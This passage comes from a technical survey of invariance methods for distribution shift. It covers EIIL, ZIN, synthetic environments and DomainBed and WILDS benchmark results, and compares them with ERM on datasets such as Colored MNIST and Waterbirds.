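1. Train a reference model $\tilde\Phi$, usually by ERM.
2. Keep the reference model fixed and divide the examples into two environments so that it violates invariance as much as possible.
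3. Discard the reference model and train a new one on the inferred environments, using IRM or group DRO.

For the second step, let $q_i(e)$ be the probability that example $i$ belongs to environment $e$. The risk of the reference model in that environment is

$$\tilde R^e(\tilde\Phi, q) = \frac{\sum_i q_i(e)\,\ell(\tilde\Phi(x_i), y_i)}{\sum_i q_i(e)}.$$

EIIL holds the model fixed and adjusts $q$ to maximise the size of IRMv1's gradient, $\nabla_{w \mid w=1}\tilde R^e(w \cdot \tilde\Phi, q)$, which IRM chooses a representation to make small in given environments. Increasing $w$ makes every prediction more confident, which lowers the loss on examples the model gets right and raises it on those it gets wrong. The two kinds of example therefore contribute to the gradient with opposite signs, and separating them makes it large in both environments.

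On Colored MNIST, ERM mostly learns the colour, so EIIL roughly separates the images whose colour matches the label from those whose colour does not. Colour then predicts the label almost perfectly in one environment and predicts the wrong label in the other, a much stronger contrast than in the original environments. The digit's shape still matches the label about 75% of the time in both, because colour mismatches occur at random, regardless of the digit.

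Creager and colleagues also tested the method on three other datasets. Waterbirds consists of photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. Civil Comments contains online comments that people labelled toxic or not, and the groups depend on which identities a comment mentions. Adult-Confounded is a set of census records in which race and sex predict income in the training data, but this relation reverses in the test data.

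| Dataset and measure | ERM | EIIL | Method given the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, test accuracy | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% (IRM) |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% (group DRO) |
| Civil Comments, worst group | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% (group DRO) |
| Adult-Confounded, test accuracy | 31.1% | 78.8% | not reported |

EIIL did much better than ERM on all four, but its average accuracy was 0.4 points lower on Waterbirds and 1.5 points lower on Civil Comments. Its lead over IRM on Colored MNIST is small compared with the variation between runs, which was more than two points for both methods. EIIL also benefited somewhat from group labels, because Creager and colleagues tuned all the methods for Civil Comments on worst-group accuracy in a labelled validation set.

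The reference model determines which feature the new model will discard. Creager and colleagues varied the share of flipped labels in Colored MNIST, which changes how reliable the digit is. When they flipped more than 20% of labels, ERM relied on colour, and EIIL matched or beat IRM. When they flipped fewer than 10%, ERM relied mainly on the digit and did well, but EIIL failed because it had separated the images by whether the digit matched the label, which made the digit look unstable and the colour look invariant. With a hand-coded reference model that used only colour, EIIL worked at every noise level. On Waterbirds, the best reference models were only partly trained, probably because networks learn the easy background colours first.

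Creager and colleagues suggest choosing a reference model that does much worse on validation data from a shifted distribution. That could work, but the validation data would be a second labelled environment.

### Two processes with the same pooled data

The dependence on a reference model reflects a general limit. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, argue that nobody can learn invariant features from pooled data without further assumptions or information, because two processes can produce the same pooled data but have different invariant features. For example, suppose that in a simplified Colored MNIST the two labels are equally common, the two environments are equally large, and mismatches in shape and colour occur independently.

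| How often the feature matches the label | Shape, first environment | Shape, second environment | Colour, first environment | Colour, second environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process A | 75% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
| Process B | 70% | 80% | 85% | 85% |

Shape is invariant in process A and colour in process B. In the pooled data from each process, shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour matches it 85% of the time, again independently. Every combination of shape, colour and label therefore has the same frequency in both processes, so any algorithm that sees only the pooled data must treat them alike, even with unlimited data. EIIL with ERM as its reference would discard colour in both cases, which is right for process A and wrong for process B.

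EIIL can still be useful, but it relies on the assumption that the feature ERM prefers is the spurious one. People may have good reason to believe this about image backgrounds, but that reason has to come from outside the data. Lin and colleagues propose recording additional information with each example, such as its time or place, and using it to infer the environments. The extra variable must be chosen carefully, because splitting the data by an effect of the target can make a true cause look unstable.

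### Synthetic environments from a single distribution

Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, also start from a single distribution, but instead of using environment labels they assume that $Y = g_0(X) + \varepsilon$, where $g_0$ is the causal function and the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of $g_0(X)$. The causal function's errors then have the same typical size whether its prediction is high or low.

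For any candidate predictor $g$, they create synthetic environments by giving examples different weights according to the prediction $g(X)$. One such environment might contain only the examples with low predictions. The risk of $g$ is the same in all these environments exactly when its expected squared error doesn't depend on the prediction. It is enough to check the environments that keep only predictions up to a threshold $s$, which leads to the penalty

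$$\mathcal{T}(g) = \int \left(\mathbb{E}\left[(Y - g(X))^2\,\mathbf{1}\{g(X) \le s\}\right] - R(g)\,P(g(X) \le s)\right)^2 dP_g(s).$$

Here $R(g)$ is the overall risk, $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $P_g$ is the distribution of the predictions. The method minimises $R(g) + \lambda\mathcal{T}(g)$. Like V-REx, it aims to equalise risks across environments. IRM's condition would not help here, because reweighting by the inputs leaves $P(Y \mid X)$ unchanged, so the best predictor using all the inputs is optimal in every synthetic environment.

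The penalty alone does not identify the causal function, because other predictors can also have constant expected error. Yang and colleagues therefore add an orthogonality condition, which requires the output of every such predictor to be uncorrelated with the noise in $Y$. They acknowledge that one cannot test this condition with data from a single distribution.

They also point out that it fails for jointly Gaussian data whenever the least-squares predictor differs from the causal function. In the running example with $s = 10$, the least-squares predictor, $(X_1 + 10X_2)/11$, has errors independent of both inputs, so its penalty is zero. Its risk is 0.91, compared with 10 for the causal predictor $X_1$, so the method chooses it for every $\lambda$. As in the argument of Lin and colleagues, the same distribution could have come from a different causal system, here one in which $X_1$ and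 $X_2$ both cause $Y$, and then the choice would be correct.

If the noise assumption holds but the orthogonality condition does not, the method still protects against changes in how common high and low predictions are, but not against a change in how $Y$ produces $X_2$. Yang and colleagues report that the method recovered the causal function in simulations that met the noise assumption. On data from gene-perturbation experiments, they combined the penalty with a method that penalises excess risk across observed environments. The combination had the lowest worst-case error in most settings, but it needs environment labels.

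## What benchmarks show about invariance methods

Most of the evidence for invariance methods so far comes from simulations and Colored MNIST. By 2020 many papers also reported gains on ordinary image datasets, but they used different networks and tuning procedures, so nobody could compare their results. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to run the methods under the same conditions, and found that plain ERM did about as well as the specialised methods.

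### How DomainBed compares methods

The 2021 conference version of DomainBed contains 14 algorithms and seven image datasets. Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST are synthetic. PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and DomainNet show the same classes of object in pictures from different sources or in different styles, and Terra Incognita contains Beery and colleagues' camera-trap pictures. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one domain at a time for testing and trained on the others. For each held-out domain, they tried 20 random combinations of hyperparameters per algorithm. Hyperparameters are settings, such as learning rate and penalty weight, that are chosen before training. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 58,000 networks in total. On every dataset except the two MNIST ones, training started from a ResNet-50 network pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs.

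Twenty settings give 20 networks, and someone has to choose one of them. In ordinary machine learning, the choice falls on the network that does best on held-out data from the same source as the test data. Domain generalisation has no such data, so any rule for choosing relies on an assumption about how the test domain relates to the training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules:

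- **Training-domain validation** sets aside a fifth of the data from each training domain and picks the network with the highest accuracy on it. This assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** trains with each setting several times, leaves out a different training domain each time, and picks the setting with the best average accuracy on the domains left out. This treats domains as draws from a common population.
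- **Test-domain validation**, or the oracle, picks the network that does best on a sample from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed one look per setting, at the end of training, and they don't consider the result a valid benchmark score.

The table gives the accuracy of ERM and IRM in percent, averaged over the held-out domains.

| Dataset | ERM, training-domain validation | IRM, training-domain validation | ERM, oracle | IRM, oracle |
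|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5 | 52.0 | 57.8 | 67.7 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.7 | 97.8 | 97.5 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 78.5 | 77.6 | 76.9 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 83.5 | 86.7 | 84.5 |
| Office-Home | 66.5 | 64.3 | 66.4 | 63.0 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 | 47.6 | 53.0 | 50.5 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 33.9 | 41.3 | 28.0 |
| Average | 66.6 | 65.4 | 68.7 | 66.9 |

With leave-one-domain-out validation, ERM averaged 63.2% and IRM 62.0%. With training-domain validation, IRM's deficit came almost entirely from DomainNet. On the other six datasets, ERM averaged 70.9% and IRM 70.6%.

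CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of the features across domains, had the best average, reaching 67.5% with training-domain validation. With leave-one-domain-out validation it scored 65.0%, 1.8 points above ERM, which contradicts Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's statement that no method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three rules. They report that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant.

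Small differences in these averages are not very reliable. In the first version of the study, from 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested nine algorithms, and IRM beat ERM by 69.2% to 68.9% under the oracle rule. In the 2021 version, IRM was 1.8 points behind ERM.

The choice of network mattered more than the choice of algorithm. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz replaced ResNet-50 with the smaller ResNet-18, ERM's average accuracy fell by 3.7 points. Without the two digit datasets, which used another network throughout, the fall was about 5 points on the remaining five. The larger network also helps to explain why their ERM matched the best published results. On four common datasets it averaged 81.9%, while the best earlier method for each averaged 81.6%.

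### Why the choice of model is part of the problem

IRM has a large advantage over ERM only on Colored MNIST, and only when the experimenter can use the test domain to choose a model. DomainBed's version has three domains, in which colour matches the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time. Suppose the third is the test domain, and the 20 networks include one that classifies by digit and one that classifies by colour. The digit network is right 75% of the time in every domain. The colour network is right 85% of the time on average in the training domains but only 10% in the test domain, so training-domain validation selects the colour network.

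Leave-one-domain-out validation would also pick a model that relies on colour, because a colour rule learned in one training domain is right 80% or 90% of the time in the other. With only two training domains, this validation method also prevents IRM from working during model selection, since each trial network trains on a single domain and has no other to compare it with. Kamath and colleagues raised a related objection to the original Colored MNIST result, for which the settings were chosen using test accuracy.

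ERM averages 51.5% on this dataset, but its accuracy varies widely between test domains. If the domain with reversed colours is in the training data, colour matches the label in only about half of the pooled images, and ERM learns to rely on the digit. Accuracies of about 73% in two test domains and 10% in the third would give an average of 52%.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that an algorithm without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters is incomplete. They also note that most of the methods can imitate ERM, because the hyperparameter search includes settings that make the penalty negligible. If validation on the training domains favours those settings, a tie with ERM gives little evidence about how a strong penalty would perform.

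Tang and Liu (2024), in *CRIC*, propose to measure invariance separately from accuracy, because a comparison with ERM depends on which test data the researcher happens to use. Let $\rho(x)$ be the density of input $x$ in environment $e$ divided by its density in environment $e'$. Weighting the inputs from $e'$ by $\rho$ makes them resemble the inputs from $e$. If $\Phi$ is invariant, then

$$\mathbb{E}^{e'}\left[\mathbb{E}^{e'}[Y \mid \Phi(X)]\;\rho(X)\right] = \mathbb{E}^{e}[Y],$$

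and the criterion measures how far the two sides differ. To estimate it, however, Tang and Liu replace the conditional average in both environments with the output of one learned predictor $f$. The weighted average of $f(X)$ in $e'$ then equals its plain average in $e$ for every $f$, invariant or not. With exact weights and enough data, the estimated difference would be zero even for a predictor that used only colour. A useful estimate would need a separate fit of $Y$ in each environment.

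### Shifts between real hospitals and cameras

Classifying pictures in different styles is a somewhat artificial test, since, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark, anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would simply label a few. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) worked with specialists in each field to choose the ten datasets in *WILDS*, which have shifts that arise in applications. The table shows four of these datasets, and its third column gives ERM's score without the shift. For the first two datasets, this is the score on new examples from the training domains. For RxRx1, it is the score after training on a mixture that includes the test domains. For CivilComments, it is the average score over all comments instead of the score on the worst group.

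| Task and measure | Domains | ERM without the shift | ERM with the shift | IRM with the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam: animal species, F1 score averaged over species | 323 camera traps | 47.0 | 31.0 | 15.1 |
| Camelyon17: tumours in tissue slides, accuracy | 5 hospitals | 93.2 | 70.3 | 64.2 |
| RxRx1: which gene a treatment disrupted, from cell images, accuracy | 51 experimental batches | 39.8 | 29.9 | 8.2 |
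| CivilComments: toxic comments, accuracy for the worst group | 16 demographic groups | 92.2 | 56.0 | 66.3 |

IRM scored below ERM on eight of the nine datasets where Koh and colleagues tried it. Some of these differences are within the variation between runs. On Camelyon17, for instance, the standard deviation was 6.4 points for ERM and 8.1 for IRM. The gaps on iWildCam and RxRx1 are much too large to be explained by this variation. IRM scored higher only on CivilComments, and Koh and colleagues attribute that gain to the implementation sampling the minority groups more often, so it does not show that IRM's penalty works.

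Accuracy can drop between two places because the task is harder in the second, rather than because of the distribution shift. Koh and colleagues give the example of detecting heads of wheat, which is harder where the plants grow close together. Where they had enough data, they therefore tried to compare models trained with and without data similar to the test set. They also examined records of police stops in New York, where the task was to predict whether a suspect had a weapon. Accuracy differed greatly between racial groups and locations, but training specifically on the groups with the worst results did not help. They concluded that the labels for those groups were noisier and left the dataset out of the benchmark.

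The two benchmarks gave different results on which validation data is best for model selection. In DomainBed, validating on the training domains led to better test accuracy than leave-one-domain-out validation. Koh and colleagues validated on separate domains, such as cameras that appear in neither the training nor the test data, and found that this worked at least as well as validating on the training domains. They suggest that the number of domains may explain the difference. When there are hundreds of cameras, accuracy on a few held-out ones is a reasonable guide to accuracy on a new one, but when there are only a few image styles, accuracy on cartoons may indicate little about accuracy on sketches.

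### Explanations for ERM's strength

One explanation is that every DomainBed dataset except Colored MNIST probably contains only covariate shift, in which case ERM with unlimited data already satisfies IRM's condition.

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, ask whether IRM might still need fewer examples in that case. They consider a finite set $\mathcal{H}$ of candidate predictors, a loss of at most $L$ and a gradient in IRM's penalty of at most $L'$. They want a predictor whose risk is within $\nu$ of the best possible, with a probability of failure of at most $\delta$, and they allow the squared gradient a slack of $\epsilon$. Under covariate shift, the following numbers of examples are sufficient:

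$$n_{\mathrm{ERM}} = \frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}, \qquad n_{\mathrm{IRM}} = \max\left\{\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{4|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta},\; \frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}\right\}.$$

With a million candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, the first term of the bound for IRM is only 4% larger than the bound for ERM. The second term can be larger if $\epsilon$ is small. These are upper bounds on the data needed, so they can't prove that either method needs more than the other, but they give no reason to expect an advantage for IRM.

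The result is different if the input contains effects of the target, or if a hidden variable influences both. ERM then stays biased even with unlimited data. For a class of linear and polynomial models, IRM comes within a distance of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the invariant predictor, with

$$n_{\mathrm{IRM}} = \frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}.$$

Under this bound, halving the distance requires cutting the slack to a quarter, and therefore 16 times as many examples. The theorem also requires on the order of $d^p$ environments for $d$ inputs and polynomials of degree $p$, or on the order of 100 for ten inputs and degree two.

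Ahuja and colleagues tested the prediction on four versions of Colored MNIST. In one, the spurious correlation came only from how they selected the images, a form of covariate shift, and neither IRM nor ERM was consistently better. In the other three, the colour was an effect of the label, shared a hidden cause with it, or both. IRM did much better than ERM on all three, and ERM still did poorly with more data. They suspect that many datasets labelled by humans contain no features caused by the label, which would explain DomainBed's results.

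A related explanation is that the problem is realisable, meaning that some predictor makes no errors in any domain. IRM's constraint then gives it no advantage over ERM. Both methods can still miss that predictor, because many predictors can fit the training domains perfectly and give different predictions in a new one. On Terra Incognita, for example, people can presumably name most of the animals, but ERM's accuracy at new locations was only 46.1%.

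Having too few environments for the number of spurious dimensions could also explain the poor results. This fits DomainBed, but it can't be the main problem on iWildCam, where IRM had many cameras to learn from and still scored half as much as ERM. The mix of species there probably varies from camera to camera, which can violate IRM's condition even for features that depend only on the animal.

The methods themselves may be weak. IRMv1's penalty can vanish for predictors that are not invariant, and a network that memorises its training images makes it zero automatically. IRM does much worse than ERM on DomainNet and RxRx1. Poor optimisation would explain this better than the absence of a spurious correlation, because without a spurious correlation IRM should perform about as well as ERM.

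Older theory helps little in choosing between these explanations. A classical result bounds the error in a new domain by the training error plus a measure of how much the two domains differ. In *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) found that this bound does not closely account for ERM's performance.

### Pretrained models and recent comparisons

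A held-out domain may not be new to a pretrained network. On PACS in DomainBed, ERM's accuracy was 97.2% when photographs were held out and 79.3% when sketches were. The network had seen no photographs from PACS, but it had been pretrained on ImageNet, which consists of labelled photographs. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that the main influence on an ImageNet-pretrained network's accuracy in new domains is its accuracy on ImageNet.

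*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends starting from self-supervised weights, which a network learns without labels, and testing every trained model on several domains. It warns that information about the test data can leak into the results even under DomainBed's rules. Pretraining on web images makes this leakage worse, because the web contains cartoons, sketches and paintings of most common objects. High accuracy may then reflect pretraining that covered the test domain rather than an ability to handle unfamiliar domains.

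Broad pretraining has not stopped models from relying on misleading cues, as OpenAI's o3 did on the SpuriVerse test. Ordinary fine-tuning can reduce this reliance. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two open models that answer questions about images, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on mixtures of ordinary questions and questions with a misleading cue. As the share of questions with a misleading cue rose from 0% to 100%, both models became more accurate on questions with kinds of cue absent from the fine-tuning data, but less accurate on ordinary questions. Yang and colleagues suspect that the models had learned new shortcuts.

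The largest recent gains over ERM come from tests with a deliberate spurious correlation, and from methods that are allowed to use data from the test domain. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes a method that protects against a range of plausible target distributions and needs only a very small number of unlabelled images from the new domain. Its accuracy in that domain exceeded ERM's by 38.9 points on Waterbirds, 49.5 points on CelebA (portraits in which gender is the misleading attribute) and 6.6 points on Colored MNIST. Several established adaptation methods did worse than ERM, probably because they match the overall distribution of the features and can align the backgrounds instead of the birds. These results show that a method can beat ERM by a wide margin when a spurious correlation dominates, but they aren't comparable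 with DomainBed's results, which come from methods that use no data from the test domain.

Slavutsky and Blei also report that their model outperforms invariance methods in several settings with new environments, but they designed it for cases that violate IRM's assumptions.

### Whether the benchmarks contain the right kind of shift

In many benchmarks, the models that are more accurate on the training domains are also more accurate on the test domains. This pattern is called accuracy on the line, because the two accuracies lie close to a rising line when plotted against each other. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that such a benchmark can't test robustness to spurious correlations. If using a spurious feature raised accuracy in training but lowered it in the test domain, the models that used it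 most would do well in training and badly in the test domain.

The Colored MNIST probabilities illustrate the argument. Suppose a network predicts from the colour on a random share $q$ of the images and from the digit on the rest. Its accuracy in the two original training environments averages $75 + 10q$ percent. The next table gives its accuracy in two possible test environments.

| How often colour matches the label in the test environment | Test accuracy, percent | As $q$ rises |
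|---|---|---|
| 10% | $75 - 65q$ | Training accuracy rises, test accuracy falls |
| 80% | $75 + 5q$ | Both rise |

In both cases, colour is a spurious feature whose reliability falls. But if it falls only from 85% to 80%, colour still predicts the label better than the digit does, and the network that uses colour most has the highest test accuracy. An invariance method that removed colour would score lower than ERM, although it worked as intended. A benchmark can favour invariance methods only if the spurious feature becomes less reliable than the invariant ones.

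Benchmark results depend on the training domains as much as on the test domain. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) adds a fourth domain to DomainBed's version of Colored MNIST. When colour matched the label 70% of the time in the added domain, the standard methods did far worse in their worst domain than in a typical one. When it matched 20% of the time, the gap almost closed. The likely reason is how well colour predicts the label in the three domains left for training when the domain with the reversed colour correlation is held out. With the 70% domain, colour matches the label 80% of the time on average, compared with 75% for the digit. With the 20% domain, colour's average falls to 63%, so even ERM would tend to rely on the digit.

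The opposing interpretation is that accuracy on the line shows that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. If models usually keep the same ranking when tested on new hospitals and cameras, then the benchmarks represent deployment fairly and ERM is a sensible default. WILDS partly supports this view, because its shifts come from real applications and cause large drops in performance, yet IRM did not reduce those drops. The tabular study by Nastl and Hardt also supports it, since models that used all the features did best on new domains.

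Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reply in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that the rising line can result from averaging over very different test examples. Their method, OODSelect, searches test data for subsets in which the trend does not hold, and it found such subsets in widely used benchmarks. Mislabelled images would also form a group on which better models score worse, so the evidence depends on their finding that the subsets are semantically coherent, meaning that the examples share recognisable content.

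*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that label errors together with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation between the two accuracies negative. A falling line therefore doesn't prove that a spurious correlation has reversed, and a model may still use spurious features when the line rises.

Both sides could be right about different applications. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen objects to the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accurate performance in deployment, and points to critical uses in which models need more protection. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model will use it at one site, and good average performance across many sites would not help much if the hospital's own scanner reversed a cue the model relied on.

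### Reading the new environment instead of ignoring it

A model that can identify its environment does not need to discard the unstable features. The method of Blanchard and colleagues uses unlabelled inputs from the new domain to do this, and adaptive risk minimisation (ARM), from 2020, trains a network to adapt to a batch of such inputs.

Colored MNIST shows how unlabelled images can be informative. If colour mismatches the label with probability $p$, the class suggested by the digit and the class suggested by the colour agree with probability

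$$0.75(1-p) + 0.25p = 0.75 - 0.5p.$$

Colour and digit shape agree 70% of the time at $p = 0.1$ and 30% of the time at $p = 0.9$. A hundred unlabelled images are enough to distinguish the two cases, since the standard error of the observed share is under 5 percentage points. A model given $p = 0.9$ could reverse the colour rule and be right 90% of the time, whereas no invariant predictor can exceed 75%. But the model has to learn what a low rate of agreement implies, and the training environments, with $p = 0.1$ and $p = 0.2$, contain no examples of a low rate.

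Two methods that take this approach, ARM and the method of Blanchard and colleagues, averaged 66.1% and 66.2% in DomainBed with training-domain validation, both slightly below ERM. On Colored MNIST, ARM reached 56.2%, the best of all 14 algorithms and 4.7 points above ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already written in 2020 that they saw promise in algorithms that adapt at test time.

Gupta and colleagues developed the idea for transformers, the type of network behind large language models, in *Context is Environment* (2023). Language models can adjust to examples in their prompt without changing their weights, and the paper treats unlabelled inputs from an environment as a prompt of this kind. In training, the network reads a sequence of inputs from one environment and predicts each label from the current input and the earlier ones. In a new environment, it can refine its predictions as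 more unlabelled inputs arrive. The paper reports significant improvements in accuracy on new environments.

Context helps only if the inputs reveal how their relation to the target has changed. In the model of Slavutsky and Blei, each hospital's shift in diagnostic standards is independent of its patients' X-rays. A network therefore needs labelled cases to learn about the shift, however many unlabelled X-rays it reads.
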